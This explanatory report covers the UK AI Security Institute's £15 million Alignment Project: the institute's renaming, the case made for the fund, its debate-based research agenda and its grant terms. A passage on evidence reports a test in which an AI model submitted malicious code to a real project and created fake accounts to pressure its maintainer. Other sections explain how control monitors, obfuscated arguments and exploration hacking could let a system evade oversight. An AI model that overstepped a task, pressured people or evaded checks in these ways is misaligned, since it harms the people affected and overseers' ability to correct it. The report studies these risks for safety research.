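# The Launch of the UK's Alignment Project in July 2025

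## The AI Security Institute and its change of name

On 30 July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), announced the Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. AISI, a government research body that mainly tests advanced AI models, leads the fund. DSIT's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services among the backers.

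Projects must address one of two questions, which the AI Security Institute set out in *Our priority research areas*. The first, which researchers call control, is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them. The second, which they call alignment, is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent edit the code that runs its servers. A control researcher assumes that the agent may try to plant a security hole, and tests whether a second AI model monitoring it, or tighter limits on its access, would catch or block the attempt. An alignment researcher works on how to train an agent that would not try. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives a reason for doing both. Existing alignment methods cannot guarantee that a system's goals match what people intended,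 so control is also needed. But oversight and control will probably become unreliable as systems grow more capable, and safety will then depend heavily on alignment. Both aim to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot correct or stop it.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely. The fund is named only for alignment but pays for both kinds of work. When the AI Security Institute announced the first grants, it defined alignment research broadly enough to include keeping AI under human oversight and control.

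### Origins and remit

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the institute in a speech on 26 October 2023 (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). His government had already put £100 million into the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that evaluated the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. A week after the speech, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair.

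The remit was wide. In the founding press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it ran from social harms such as bias and misinformation to an outcome that ministers thought very unlikely but extreme, "humanity losing control of AI completely". A policy paper of the same month, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for early testing:

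- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that a malicious person could turn to cybercrime, disinformation or weapons;
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy harms, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy;
- system safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards hold up against people trying to break them;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators, self-replication or adapting to human attempts to intervene.

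DSIT wrote, "Both AI safety and security are in scope." The paper also allowed the institute to carry out and support fundamental safety research that others had neglected, which left room for something like the later fund. Under the paper's terms, the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

The AI Safety Institute's first priority was testing. In a progress report of February 2024, it counted 23 technical researchers, said that it had begun testing models before their release, and named Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as the research director who would lead its work on societal impacts. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026) describes an operating model that still revolves around seeing the most advanced models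 before the public does. That access depends on the companies' goodwill, because the institute has no legal power to demand it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also list "becoming a research funder" as something the institute should avoid, although by then it had led the Alignment Project for more than a year. Their warning shows how firmly observers associated the institute with testing.

### The renaming

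After Labour won the general election of July 2024, Peter Kyle became technology secretary, the minister in charge of DSIT. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The timing affected how people interpreted the new name. Three days earlier, an international AI summit in Paris had ended with the UK and the United States refusing to sign its declaration. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* that 60 nations had endorsed the declaration. The British government cited national security and "global governance" as its reasons for not signing. At the summit, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

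Bias was the clearest loss from the institute's remit, which had named it since 2023. In the press release for the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, DSIT wrote that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", a phrase probably aimed at an audience in Washington. Freedom of speech had not been one of the institute's four testing areas. The closest subjects in those were disinformation and effects on democracy, so the government was partly ruling out work that the institute had never announced.

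In exchange, the institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and making child sexual abuse images. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the scientific capabilities of frontier models, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. Some of this was more a change of emphasis than of substance, since cybercrime and weapons had headed the 2023 list. The press release also announced a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

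Kyle otherwise promised continuity. In the press release, he said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", but in the same sentence spoke of a "renewed focus". Hogarth said that the focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) went further, telling Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which societal impacts were one of four testing priorities, or with the hiring of a research director to lead work on them.

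The institute continued some of its research on society after the change of name. *The AI Security era has begun*, in the newsletter Transformer, relayed Politico's findings that on the day it was renamed, the institute changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" on its website and removed references to unequal outcomes and to harm to individual welfare. The research agenda it published afterwards still has sections on societal resilience and on how AI might manipulate people. The agenda frames these as risks of large-scale disruption and has no separate section on discrimination.

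### Loss of control in the February documents

What happened to loss of control is harder to make out, because the government's own documents differ.

DSIT's press release gave three examples of the "serious AI risks with security implications" that the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Each involves a person using AI to do harm. The release also referred to "the most serious risks posed by the technology", which could include a system escaping human control, but it did not mention that possibility.

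Kyle gave a similar list in his speech the same day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, but after weapons and cyber-attacks he said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He later returned to the subject at more length. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Losing oversight and control of advanced AI, he said, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". This was the strongest language in a speech he had opened by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

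On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee that scrutinises DSIT, to explain the change. In the letter he repeats the passage from Munich almost word for word. He cites the Bengio report, says that the models themselves may pose risks, admits that nobody yet knows the full extent of these risks, and concludes that "we cannot afford to ignore them". He omits the words about catastrophe that came next in Munich, and the earlier line about human control. The written statement of the same day has the same cut, though it adds that the institute "will be critical to this mission".

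Ministers' offices shorten texts for many reasons, and a letter to a committee chair is drier than a conference speech, so the differences in wording may mean little. Still, the risk appeared in every version issued under Kyle's name alone and not in the one document written for the press.

### What critics said

Most of the criticism concerned bias. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, gave the fullest response. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* printed it at length. Birtwistle said the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", and he was "deeply concerned" that it had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He called fast action on criminal misuse laudable, but saw a range of harms that the government had promised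 to tackle through the institute and now might not tackle anywhere. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglect could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

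Kyle's letter to Onwurah gave a partial answer. He wrote that DSIT was dealing with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that AI products are safe and responsible to adopt. The 2023 paper had promised that government scientists would test the most advanced models for bias, and neither of these replaces that testing.

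The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected separately to the links with defence. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear models for military use before they were ready, and wanted evaluation to be insulated from industry partnerships. By contrast, Ayesha Bhatti, head of UK and EU policy at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the government should have given up the focus on "narrow AI risk" and built an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice.

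A smaller group of critics worried about loss of control, and the differences between the press release and the speech seem to explain much of what they wrote. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported for Fortune that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". Fortune published the article just after midnight on 14 February, British time, so Meyer had the press release but not the speech. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) gives a more developed argument, that safety in ordinary English means preventing harm in general, including harm from faulty machines, while security implies an attacker. An institute that confined itself to harms with a clear perpetrator would therefore miss those caused by the machines themselves. This argument is sound about the word but weaker as a description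 of the institute, because the harms that the Center for AI Policy lists are those in the press release, and it does not mention what Kyle said in Munich about human control.

Hogarth offered some reassurance on this point in a statement that Transformer quoted. He said that bad actors were not the only threat to security and that the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Transformer argued that the critics had it backwards. It thought the government was courting the Trump administration by dropping the politically toxic subject of bias, and that this concentrated the institute on catastrophic risks under a name that fewer politicians would object to. A government spokesperson told the trade magazine SC UK, for its piece *More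 Than a Name*, that the institute's mandate was "crystal clear": to identify and mitigate the most serious risks from AI. This did not resolve the disagreement over which risks counted.

The research agenda supports what Hogarth and Transformer said about loss of control. The AI Security Institute lists autonomous systems there as a risk area, alongside cyber and criminal misuse, and gives control and alignment separate sections. But the agenda came later than the press release, speech, letter and written statement of February 2025, none of which contains the word "alignment". The new name also fits the control half of the fund's programme better than the alignment half. Control research treats an AI system as a possible adversary and borrows from the methods that organisations use against disloyal staff and intruders, so "security" describes it well. Alignment research is more like building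 a sound aeroplane. In July Kyle said that alignment had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one", but in February he had said only that its scientists wanted to understand how AI could escape human control. He left open whether "security" also included paying people to design AI that would not try to escape.

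## The reasons given for the fund

With the Alignment Project, ministers settled what the February documents had left open: the institute would fund alignment research too. The UK government gave its reasons in the press release of 30 July 2025. They appear in different parts of the text, but together they form an argument in six steps:

1. AI systems are gaining capabilities very quickly.
2. Today's methods of controlling them will probably not suffice for stronger systems.
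3. Alignment research has too little money and moves too slowly.
4. No country can solve the problem alone, so governments must coordinate.
5. Solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to the adoption of AI, a lack of trust.
6. Wider adoption would bring growth, better public services and skilled jobs.

### How well the release supports its argument

The release cites a source only for its claim that models were improving rapidly and had PhD-level knowledge in some areas. The source is the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio's review of the evidence. It is not quite independent. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute coordinated the interim version of the review in May 2024, and Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board. This matters little because few people in the field doubted that models were improving fast.

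The case for the fund depends much more on the claim that today's methods will fall short. If the training that keeps current models well behaved also worked on much stronger ones, there would be little need for the fund. The government made the claim in half a sentence and gave no evidence. The 2026 version of The Alignment Project's website mentions "signs from small-scale experiments" that advanced AI could undermine its intended objectives, but names no experiment.

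The institute has since found stronger evidence by accident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped its task in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The premise therefore looks stronger in late 2026 than it did at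 the launch, at least for alignment training on its own.

Alignment research may well have been short of money, but the release also gives no figures to show by how much. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* supplied some. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, so £15 million (about $20 million) was a substantial addition. But the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, was already spending £59 million on a single programme called Safeguarded AI. Neither sum includes what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

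The government supported its case for international action by citing "a growing global consensus" that alignment is among the most urgent technical challenges. Its evidence was the coalition, whose public bodies came from only two countries, the UK and Canada. The release did not include a better argument, which is that every country can use published alignment research regardless of who paid for it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. A shared fund is one way to address that problem.

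The weakest part of the argument is the claim about trust, which has to connect the case about safety to the case about the economy. The release contains no evidence that distrust holds back adoption or that alignment research would reduce it, and no estimate of the growth that wider adoption would bring. People who distrust AI may be thinking of invented answers, lost jobs or biased decisions. A method that keeps a future system from deceiving its operators would do little for a hospital manager who worries that a triage tool treats some patients unfairly. Five months earlier, the government had dropped some of the work most likely to affect trust, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI.

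### The minister, the scientist and the partners

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave different reasons for supporting the fund. Kyle presented alignment mainly as something a country needs in order to use AI more. He began with systems that already exceed human performance in some areas, moved to national security and protecting the public, and ended with AI that would be better at delivering "the growth, better public services, and high-skilled jobs" of the Plan for Change, Labour's programme of national goals. He did not mention losing control of AI, which he had called catastrophic in Munich.

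Irving warned that capable but misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control". He called alignment "under-resourced" and said that progress was too slow compared with the pace of AI development. His stated aim was to "increase the chance" that transformative AI serves humanity reliably, and he did not mention Britain, growth or jobs.

Irving had argued from the same premise in October 2024 but reached a different conclusion. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that progress on safety was too slow, and that every existing technical approach still had milestones to reach before anyone could confidently rely on it. He thought many of these approaches might work given enough time, so he wanted governments to bring the risks into the open and help people coordinate on safer decisions, against the market pressure to put speed first. In July 2025 he again called coordination necessary,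 but now he meant funders and researchers pooling money, computing power and ideas. The fund might speed up safety research, but nothing in the release would slow down the development that Irving was comparing it with.

The partners' statements fall between these two positions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was close to Irving when he said that as systems become more intelligent, it is urgent to understand how they work. Mark Greaves of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences was also close to Irving. He called alignment a great scientific challenge and hoped to draw in "brilliant minds from other fields". Nora Ammann of ARIA expected alignment to shape "the next decade of AI adoption", but was most excited about mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced systems. John Davies of Amazon Web Services described the control experiments and stress tests that researchers could run on the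 company's computers, and then spoke of innovation with trust "at the forefront".

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, gave reasons closest to Kyle's. He started with Canada's economic future and investment in scale, infrastructure and adoption before he mentioned making AI reliable. On the whole, ministers talked about the economy and researchers talked about the alignment problem. Although Clark's company sells AI, he did not mention adoption.

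### The American plan of the week before

Transformer reported that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, and saw the British launch as further endorsement of alignment as a legitimate and urgent problem. The subjects overlap, but the American commitment was vaguer than this comparison suggests. The White House plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. The section recommends a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses, but it names no sum of money. It does not contain the word "alignment", which the plan uses elsewhere for Chinese models that follow Communist Party talking points.

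The British and American reasons overlap only in part. The White House argues that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes systems hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. In a separate section, it blames slow adoption partly on distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards, but the remedies it proposes there are test sites, national standards and a "try-first" culture. Both governments wanted research that would let people use AI more and thought that distrust was slowing adoption, but only the British government offered alignment research as a remedy for that distrust.

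### Whether this was the institute's work "since day one"

Kyle followed his claim about alignment by describing the institute's work "since day one" as safeguarding national security and protecting the public from the most serious risks of AI. His claim was correct if he meant only that the institute had been doing this protective work from the start.

The claim does not hold up as a statement about alignment research. When Irving arrived in April 2024, five months after the founding, most of the technical work was testing models for dangerous capabilities and testing how well their safeguards held. Before joining, he asked what he would work on if colleagues already had evaluations covered. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard.

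UK AISI's dated posts show the same order. In February 2024 it explained its approach to testing. In August 2024 it announced plans to sketch safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, for risks from loss of control. It published its approach to technical solutions for loss of control in March 2025 and its general research agenda on 6 May. The alignment team published its own agenda the next day, twelve weeks before the fund launched. The institute had planned to test for loss of control from 2023, but it took another year and a half to publish a detailed programme for building models that would not try to escape oversight.

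### The alignment team's plan

*UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* makes a much more specific scientific case for the fund than the press release does. The team believes that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond AGI, and it attributes part of the problem to how researchers choose what to study. Because nobody fully understands how the strands of alignment research depend on one another, researchers tend to pick questions that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that matter just as much.

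To remedy this, the team first writes out the argument that a system trained with a proposed alignment method would be safe. It marks the claims that nobody can yet support and, where it can, restates these gaps as well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. It then looks for people with the right expertise who do not work on alignment, and pays them to solve the problems. The team thought the problems already known could occupy ten times as many theorists. This estimate supports Irving's description of alignment as "under-resourced" better than anything in the release, because it concerns how much useful work is going undone.

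The team chose to begin with honesty because a dishonest system could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. People could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm. The team also wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, meaning proofs that a training process will produce a system with a given property if it has enough resources, such as good human data and training time. These would be a middle ground between testing today's models, which may reveal too little about stronger ones, and complete mathematical verification of a neural network, which may be infeasible. Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, also favour provable guarantees. Goldwasser's reason is that AI is an attractive target for attackers.

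Such a proof usually allows a small error rate, ε. If ε is 0.1 per cent and people ask the system a million questions, about a thousand answers will be wrong. That may be tolerable if the errors fall at random, but a capable and deceptive system could make its thousand errors on the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage. The team acknowledges this, so it does not think a guarantee of being right most of the time is enough when the stakes are high.

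### A worked example: obfuscated arguments

The team first applied its plan to debate, a method that Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue before a human judge about a question that is too hard for the judge to settle directly, such as whether a large program contains a hidden security hole. One system claims that the program has none, and splits this claim into smaller ones. The other attacks whichever of these it thinks is false. The first system then splits that claim, and the process repeats until the judge can check what is left. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, so that training systems to win would also train them to be honest.

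To show that debate had produced a trustworthy system, a developer would have to defend four claims:

- training has taught the systems to play the game well;
- the game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well;
- the systems will behave in much the same way after deployment;
- correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Obfuscated arguments undermine the claim that the game rewards correct answers. Suppose the program does contain a hole, and the dishonest system splits its false claim into ten parts, each part into ten more, and so on for six levels. This produces a million small statements. One is false, and neither system knows which. The honest system may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but it has only a one in a million chance of guessing which statement is false. The judge will almost always check a true statement and side with the dishonest system.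 The judge cannot reject arguments for being long, because honest answers to hard questions are often long too.

Another level would multiply the number of statements by ten but add only one more exchange to the debate, because the dishonest system has to write out only the branches its opponent challenges. In complexity theory terms, the honest system may need exponential time to refute an argument that the dishonest one can build in polynomial time.

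In May 2025 the team was working on a new version, prover-estimator debate, to get round this problem. One system, the prover, splits up the claim. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is, and can spread its doubt over all of them without finding the flaw. The prover must then pick a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong, which is difficult if it does not know where its own flaw lies. The method may work only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. An argument made of a million independent statements, each 99.9999 per cent likely, is not stable, because the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent.

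This leaves gaps that people from quite different fields could work on:

- **Complexity theory.** The prover has to estimate probabilities accurately. Can theorists relax this requirement, or find ways to turn unstable arguments into stable ones?
- **Game theory and learning theory.** The proofs describe what happens once both systems play well. Will training get them there if a model deliberately avoids trying out behaviour that training would reinforce, a problem known as exploration hacking?
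- **Cognitive science.** Human judges make systematic mistakes on some subjects. How should a debate put questions to them?
- **Machine learning.** Do obfuscated arguments appear in debates between real models, or only in theory?

A complexity theorist could make progress on such a question without knowing how the rest of the safety argument works.

### From the plan to the list of research areas

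The fund applied this plan to recruitment through its list of research areas. The Alignment Project grouped its questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggested that readers skip to their own field. The areas include learning theory and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward). This grouping lets newcomers start from what they already know, whereas a list for people already in the field might have started from known risks or methods.

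Many of the alignment questions concern debate and other forms of scalable oversight, which are ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. The fund said this reflects what the institute's teams and their collaborators had worked on so far, not a ranking, and it welcomed proposals on problems outside the list. Still, applicants are likely to favour the areas with the most detailed questions. The fund said it had deliberately chosen areas that AI safety researchers underrate, and the area it had developed furthest was debate, a method its own chief scientist had helped invent.

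A commenter on the agenda raised a related doubt about the team's plan to define ideas formally before applying them. The commenter did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. Starting with a formal definition may be feasible for narrow ideas, the commenter argued, but "systematic human error" is broad, because every error looks systematic given a detailed enough model of a person. Formalising it could therefore become as hard as the whole alignment problem. The commenter thought researchers should instead study how to build up such broad ideas safely, or how to obtain them from other learning processes.

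The team accepted in its reply that some of the results should be useful even without debate. To deal with human error without a detailed model of people, it proposed assuming only that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions. Researchers would design the debate to detect whether mistakes on the worst possible selection of questions could reverse the answer. If they could, the system would report uncertainty. The team conceded that this is still a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are unbiased. It makes the problem small enough to work on, but the system might then have to report uncertainty on many of the hard questions people would want its help with.

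## The £15 million and how researchers could get it

Every launch document put the Alignment Project's funding at around £15 million, but it was unclear what this included.

### What the sum included

In the press release, the UK government described the fund as "backed by over £15 million". It also listed up to £5 million in compute credits (prepaid use of a cloud provider's computers) from Amazon Web Services (AWS), without saying whether these were part of the £15 million. If they were, about £10 million was left for everything else; otherwise, the whole package could have been worth more than £20 million.

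The partners' announcements suggest different answers about whether the total included AWS's credits. The Government of Canada (2025) gave the most exact total, CAN$29 million or £15.9 million, and described it as an investment from a coalition that included AWS. AWS had announced only credits, so this wording suggests that the total included them. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, gave the total as over £15 million and listed the credits as something the fund would provide "in addition". Davidson was writing for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which handles Canada's contribution. Schmidt Sciences (2025) wrote that the coalition planned to direct "up to $20 million" to research, which is roughly the same sum but given as a maximum instead of a minimum.

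No launch document settles whether the £15 million included credits. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that £15 million was "available for distribution to awarded research proposals". Most readers would take that to mean £15 million in grants, but an award could combine cash and credits.

It is also unclear how much venture capital investors had committed. Schmidt Sciences wrote that the project would "seek" venture capital, which suggests that investors had not yet committed all of it. But the Canadian government counted the Safe AI Fund among the investors behind the £15.9 million, and BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes that fund as a Silicon Valley venture firm.

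Nobody published how much of the total was public money either. The only public contribution with a published figure is Canada's CAN$1 million, about £550,000 or 3 per cent of the total. Asked which organisation was ultimately paying, the institute said that a coalition was, and that DSIT funded the institute's own part in leading it. In 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put OpenAI's share of an enlarged £27 million fund at £5.6 million, but gave no breakdown of the original £15 million, so British taxpayers may have paid for most of that sum or only a small part.

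### Backers and advisers

The government named nine backers besides the institute. The table combines the two Canadian ones, which made a single contribution.

| Backer | What it is | Known contribution at launch |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Research body inside DSIT | Leadership, researchers' time and some grants; no figure |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | Government institute and research organisation | Up to CAN$1 million |
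| Amazon Web Services | Cloud provider | Up to £5 million in compute credits |
| Anthropic | AI company | Computing resources, according to Transformer; no figure |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | No figure |
| Halcyon Futures | Non-profit that supports new AI safety organisations | No figure |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture firm | No figure |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Britain's main public research funder | No figure |
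| ARIA | Public funder of high-risk research | No figure |

Anthropic's part is uncertain because the government credited only AWS with computing power. The institute later told applicants that it had a compute budget with AWS "and other providers", which fits Transformer's account. UKRI may have offered coordination more than money. Charlotte Deane, who heads its engineering and physical sciences council, spoke in the press release of "coordinating our efforts" and did not mention funding. Davidson wrote that Canada's contribution was specifically for Canadian research, so at least a small part of the global fund was closed to research elsewhere.

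The advisory board had seven members. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley, have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The others were:

- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University;
- Zico Kolter, head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University;
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control;
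- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind;
- Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science at New York University.

Some members of the advisory board had ties to AI companies or to the fund's backers. Kolter sat on OpenAI's board, Levine worked for Google DeepMind, and Schmidt Sciences had supported research by both Kolter and Bengio. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and they would matter more if the advisory board chose the grants. UK AISI said the advisory board's job was to guide the fund's direction and research focus, and the published selection process gave it no role.

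### Grants, credits and equity

At the launch, UK AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that recipients would receive funding, compute access and venture capital, as if every project would get all three. At a webinar on 11 August, applicants asked how this would work, and the institute explained that the kind of money depended on the kind of organisation.

Universities and non-profits could get grants, normally between £50,000 and £1 million, without giving up any ownership. Companies could get venture capital in exchange for a stake in the business. Credits were available on request, and a team could also ask for dedicated hardware if it needed this for security or safety reasons. Four weeks before the deadline, the institute said it would give details "in due course" of how it would allocate credits and when investors would make offers. Companies therefore had to apply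 without knowing when an offer might come.

Few companies could have taken DSIT's money instead. Under British subsidy rules, a business might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support in the previous three financial years. DSIT's model contract for the projects it would fund itself also required recipients to confirm that the funded work was not an economic activity.

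The £15 million would pay for 15 grants of £1 million or 300 grants of £50,000. If AWS's credits made up a third of the total, the cash would cover only 10 of the larger grants or 200 of the smaller ones. The coalition could also give a single project more than £1 million, leaving less for the others.

Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the institute would cover all eligible costs, including salaries, materials, software licences and travel. For overheads, applicants could claim nothing, submit their own calculation or add a flat 20 per cent of labour costs without further paperwork. The institute would not pay for contingencies. It would not pay for training either, because it expected teams to already have the necessary skills.

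The rule on training seems at odds with the aim of attracting people from other fields. The institute had invited applications even from those "just beginning to explore" alignment. But when asked about career changers, it said applicants were less likely to be approved without evidence of relevant expertise and successful work in the field. It seems to have wanted newcomers to alignment who were already accomplished in another field, such as complexity theory, rather than people new to research.

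Applicants could live in any country, but the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation. This prevented most PhD students from leading a project, though they could be collaborators. The institute offered to help independent researchers find a host to administer the grant.

### From expression of interest to decision

The first stage was short. By 10 September, six weeks after the launch, applicants had to submit an expression of interest. They had 500 words to explain the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant work. Researchers at the institute would judge each proposal on five criteria, and it had to pass them all:

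- **Relevance:** it addresses a well-defined problem that fits the fund's objectives.
- **Feasibility:** the method can achieve its goals within the time and budget.
- **Innovation:** it goes beyond incremental improvements to existing work.
- **Actionability:** it will produce tangible outputs that others can use.
- **Capacity:** the team has the expertise to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

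Theorists could have found it hard to show actionability. The guidance asked applicants to consider "industry or regulatory needs", and someone trying to prove a theorem about debate may struggle to show how the work meets them. However, the institute said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, and it accepted research papers as deliverables, so theorists did not need to promise a working tool.

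The institute planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. That left little time to read the applications, and over 800 arrived. Each shortlisted team would then work for about four weeks with a "Research Sponsor", a researcher assigned by the institute, and submit a full proposal with a detailed budget by 15 October.

A sponsor could be the most useful part of the process for an economist who had never worked on alignment. They could point out that a problem was already solved, suggest a better experiment or explain which result would matter to a safety argument. They also risked steering proposals towards the institute's own interests, which already shaped the list of research areas.

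Sponsors carried out the first quality review, so they strongly influenced which proposals reached the independent panel. They had no vote on the final proposals. The panel would assess these, so that nobody judged an application they had helped to write, and a selection board would make the decisions. Each funder could also score proposals by its own criteria. In practice the fund was more a shared application system for several funders than a single pot of money. The institute planned to tell applicants the result between 5 and 19 November, at most 16 weeks after the launch.

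### Problems with the terms

Applicants had trouble working out how long a project could last. In its launch-day answers, UK AISI recommended 4 to 6 months and said it would consider longer projects case by case. Two weeks later, it kept this range for projects it funded directly but recommended 6 to 24 months for the fund in general. In a question from the webinar, an applicant referred to a range of 4 to 18 months, and the institute answered without correcting it. The cost guidance ruled out long-term capital spending on the grounds that projects would last "4 to 6 months only".

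The revised answer makes sense if the institute had to spend its own money quickly and its partners did not. But the application form had no field for choosing a funder, so teams had to draw up a timeline without knowing which range would apply. The short range is also hard to reconcile with the £1 million ceiling. Spending that much in six months means about £167,000 a month, enough for some thirty postdoctoral researchers at roughly £5,000 each. Few theory groups could hire that many people, let alone find useful work for them in half a year.

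UK AISI at first wanted projects to begin within two weeks of signing the funding agreement. One applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit anyone. UK AISI replied that teams could build recruitment into their timelines, that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone, and that it would consider a start as late as March 2026 if a team needed one. In the revised guidance, it softened the timetable to "ideally within 2 weeks", but on a later page it still told applicants to expect a start within two weeks.

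The payment terms were harder on small organisations. The institute would pay monthly in arrears, after recipients had reported on their milestones. Under DSIT's model contract, a recipient had to spend the money before submitting a claim, which was due by the tenth working day of the next month. DSIT would pay within 30 days of approving the claim. A charity with a £600,000 grant for six months of work could therefore have spent about £250,000 before the first £100,000 arrived, even if DSIT approved its first claim at once. Unlike a university, a new non-profit may be unable to cover that gap. The institute said it might make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

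The contract carried other risks for recipients. DSIT needed the Treasury's approval to release any money, and it could change the size of a grant with reasonable notice. DSIT also shortened the notice period for ending an agreement without cause from three months to 30 working days. A university that hired a researcher for the project might have about six weeks' warning that the salary would stop. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the agreement would end.

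The institute gave no general rule on whether researchers could publish their results. Restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and it advised applicants to check before sharing results. Recipients would own any resulting intellectual property, but had to give the fund a free worldwide licence to use it. DSIT's contract treated the cost of publishing research as eligible spending, so government grants probably posed little obstacle to publication. Investors were more likely to want secrecy, which would limit the fund's benefits to other countries because those depend largely on open results. The institute could have asked every backer to accept publication as the default, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive findings.

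### How large was £15 million?

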